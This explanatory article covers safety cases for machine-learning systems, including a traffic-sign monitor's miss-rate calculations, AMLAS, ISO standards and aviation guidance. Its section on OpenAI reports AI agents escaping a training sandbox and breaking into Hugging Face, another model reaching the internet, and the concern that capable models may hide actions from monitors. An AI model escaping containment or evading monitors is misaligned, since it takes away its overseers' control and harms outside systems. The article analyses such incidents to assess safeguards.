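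Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, so the safety case was large even though SMIRK's operating conditions were extremely narrow. Reviewers from several organisations also inspected the requirements and the data specification line by line.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" considers the evidence sufficient for the simulator, but insists that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. It also reports that simulated data is especially limited as a source of negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. These objects cause ghost braking, so the evidence is probably weakest for the hazard that the safety cage is meant to prevent.

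### Accepting or rejecting the traffic-sign system

The traffic-sign system had 100 undetected errors in 100,000 test images, within the limit of 150. The team also has to allow for chance. If the 1,000 model errors came from only 50 drives, the upper bound on the miss rate was about 14%, as explained in the section on test sizes. With the model's error rate held at 1%, that would mean 140 undetected errors, so the system still passes.

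However, the margin is thin. The more exact calculation gave a bound of about 15%, which puts the system at the limit. The model's error rate is also an estimate, and if it were actually 1.1%, a miss rate of 14% would give 154 undetected errors. A reviewer could reasonably ask for errors from more drives before accepting the system.

Suppose the reviewer then notices that none of the test images show snow, although the car will drive in snow a tenth of the time. New tests show that the model misreads 5% of signs in snow and that the monitor misses half of those errors.

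| Conditions | Share of operation | Model's error rate | Monitor's miss rate | Undetected errors per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 90% | 1% | 10% | 90 |
| Snow | 10% | 5% | 50% | 250 |
| Total | 100% | 1.4% | 24% | 340 |

With 340 undetected errors, the argument fails. The original test was correct for the conditions it covered, and a larger test in the same conditions would only have made the team more confident in the wrong number. On these figures, the total would stay within 150 only if snow made up no more than about 2% of operation. With the cautious figure of 140 for the other conditions, snow could make up only about 0.4%.

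The team could exclude snow from the operational design domain, but the car would then need a check that switches the function off when it snows. Kläs and colleagues count every out-of-scope input as a failure, so without that check, driving in snow a tenth of the time would add 10,000 failures per 100,000 images.

Suppose this check detects snow 90% of the time, and the team uses the measured results for the snow it misses. The total falls to 115 undetected errors, which passes. If the team uses the cautious figure for the other conditions, the total is 151, which narrowly fails. The car would also lose its sign recognition for 9% of its driving, so the team might prefer to collect snowy images and retrain the model. The team would then have to measure the monitor's miss rate again.

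### What standards and guidance ask for

Standards provide a structure for this work, but teams have to choose most of the numbers themselves. Borg and colleagues note that road-vehicle standards set high-level requirements, while each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

AMLAS, published in 2021, divides the work into six stages. The team defines the scope of the safety case, sets requirements for the learned component, prepares data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it into the system. Verification has to use data that had no influence on training. In the last stage, the team tests the whole system in its operating conditions and logs erroneous behaviour. According to Kläs and colleagues, AMLAS also calls for adequate monitoring of wrong inputs, wrong outputs and broken assumptions. It doesn't explain how to combine test results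 and monitoring into a single figure, which Kläs and colleagues try to do with their calculation.

The car industry's ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see well enough in fog. Developers first show that they have controlled the dangerous scenarios they know about. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. This search should find gaps like the missing snow in the traffic-sign test. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so a team that expects altered signs needs a separate argument.

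ISO/PAS 8800, which specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out in 2024. Kläs and colleagues had listed its early draft among the standards that consider assurance cases, another name for safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case.

In aviation, the target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Valentin and colleagues point out that existing rules for aircraft software treat testing as only part of the evidence, because tests can't show that a program has no errors. EASA's proposed guidance covers machine learning that assists or works alongside a person, and it includes the model's internal representation among the things to monitor.

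Evidence about a model's internal workings can fail to distinguish a better model from a worse one. Valentin and colleagues measured how much their runway model relied on features common to all four of their image sources, such as runway edges. These features should be more dependable than the visual style of one source. The model scored about 82%, but a second version with much larger errors on the test images scored about 80%.

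### OpenAI's proposal for training frontier models

AI companies have recently started using safety cases for their most capable models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

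The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The guidelines recommend a live monitor with high recall that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the training run before it does harm. OpenAI had already set time limits in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish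 within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Up to an hour could pass after the system detects a concern before anyone intervenes. A safety case that relied on this process would have to show that the model couldn't do serious damage in that time.

OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor works. It replayed the records of the July incident with its new safeguards in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag another model that had reached the internet during training.

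These results are encouraging, but two incidents are too few to show that the monitor's miss rate is low. Even if they were a random sample, catching both would show only, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than 78% of such incidents. OpenAI also built the new safeguards after studying the first incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would vastly improve on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It describes several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring.

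The safety argument therefore depends on monitoring at that stage, whether or not anyone quantifies its contribution. To quantify how much monitoring reduces the risk, OpenAI would need a bound on the monitor's miss rate and evidence that the layers don't fail together. They could fail together because a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions from a monitor.

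### When an estimate stops being valid

An estimate applies to a particular combination of model, monitor and conditions. If one of these changes, the team can often keep part of the evidence, but it has to replace the rest before relying on the claim again.

| Event | What the team can keep | What it has to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Labelled images that nobody used for retraining | The model's errors, and the monitor's misses and false alarms on the new version; a monitor that reads activations also needs refitting |
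| New monitor or threshold | The labels and the list of model errors | Misses and false alarms, on images that nobody used to choose the new settings |
| New camera or image processing | The list of threats and the test routes | The model and monitor together, on images from the new equipment, including delays |
| New country, city or season | Results for situations that also occur there | Error and miss rates on a sample of local drives, with new weights and any new threats |
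| New reaction to an alarm | The detection results | Residual hazard and availability, in simulation or controlled trials |
| A serious error that the monitor missed | Results that the cause doesn't affect | The conditions behind the error, then a fresh sample to estimate the overall rate |

The first row is the easiest to neglect because a better model seems to need less checking. Terrosi and colleagues tested a driving controller that crashed less often after further training, but its monitor then prevented a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

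OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A team can use tests built from incidents to check whether it has fixed the problems it found, but it also needs a sample of ordinary use to estimate how often problems occur. OpenAI notes that the most useful tests reflect the variety and length of real tasks.

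An estimate can also go out of date gradually, as roads and signs change and more inputs fall out of scope. In the traffic-sign example without snow, the claim allows 50 more undetected errors than the 100 measured. If every out-of-scope image counts as an undetected error, the claim fails once such images exceed about 0.05% of the total. With the cautious figure of 140, it fails at about 0.01%. The team can estimate when the share of out-of-scope images will reach that level and schedule a new test before then.

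Regular audits can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose the team labels 10,000 random images from the road, including those that raised no alarm, and finds 25 undetected errors when the limit allows 15. If the errors are independent, a system exactly at the limit would produce 25 or more only about 1% of the time, so the team should stop relying on the estimate until it has found the cause.
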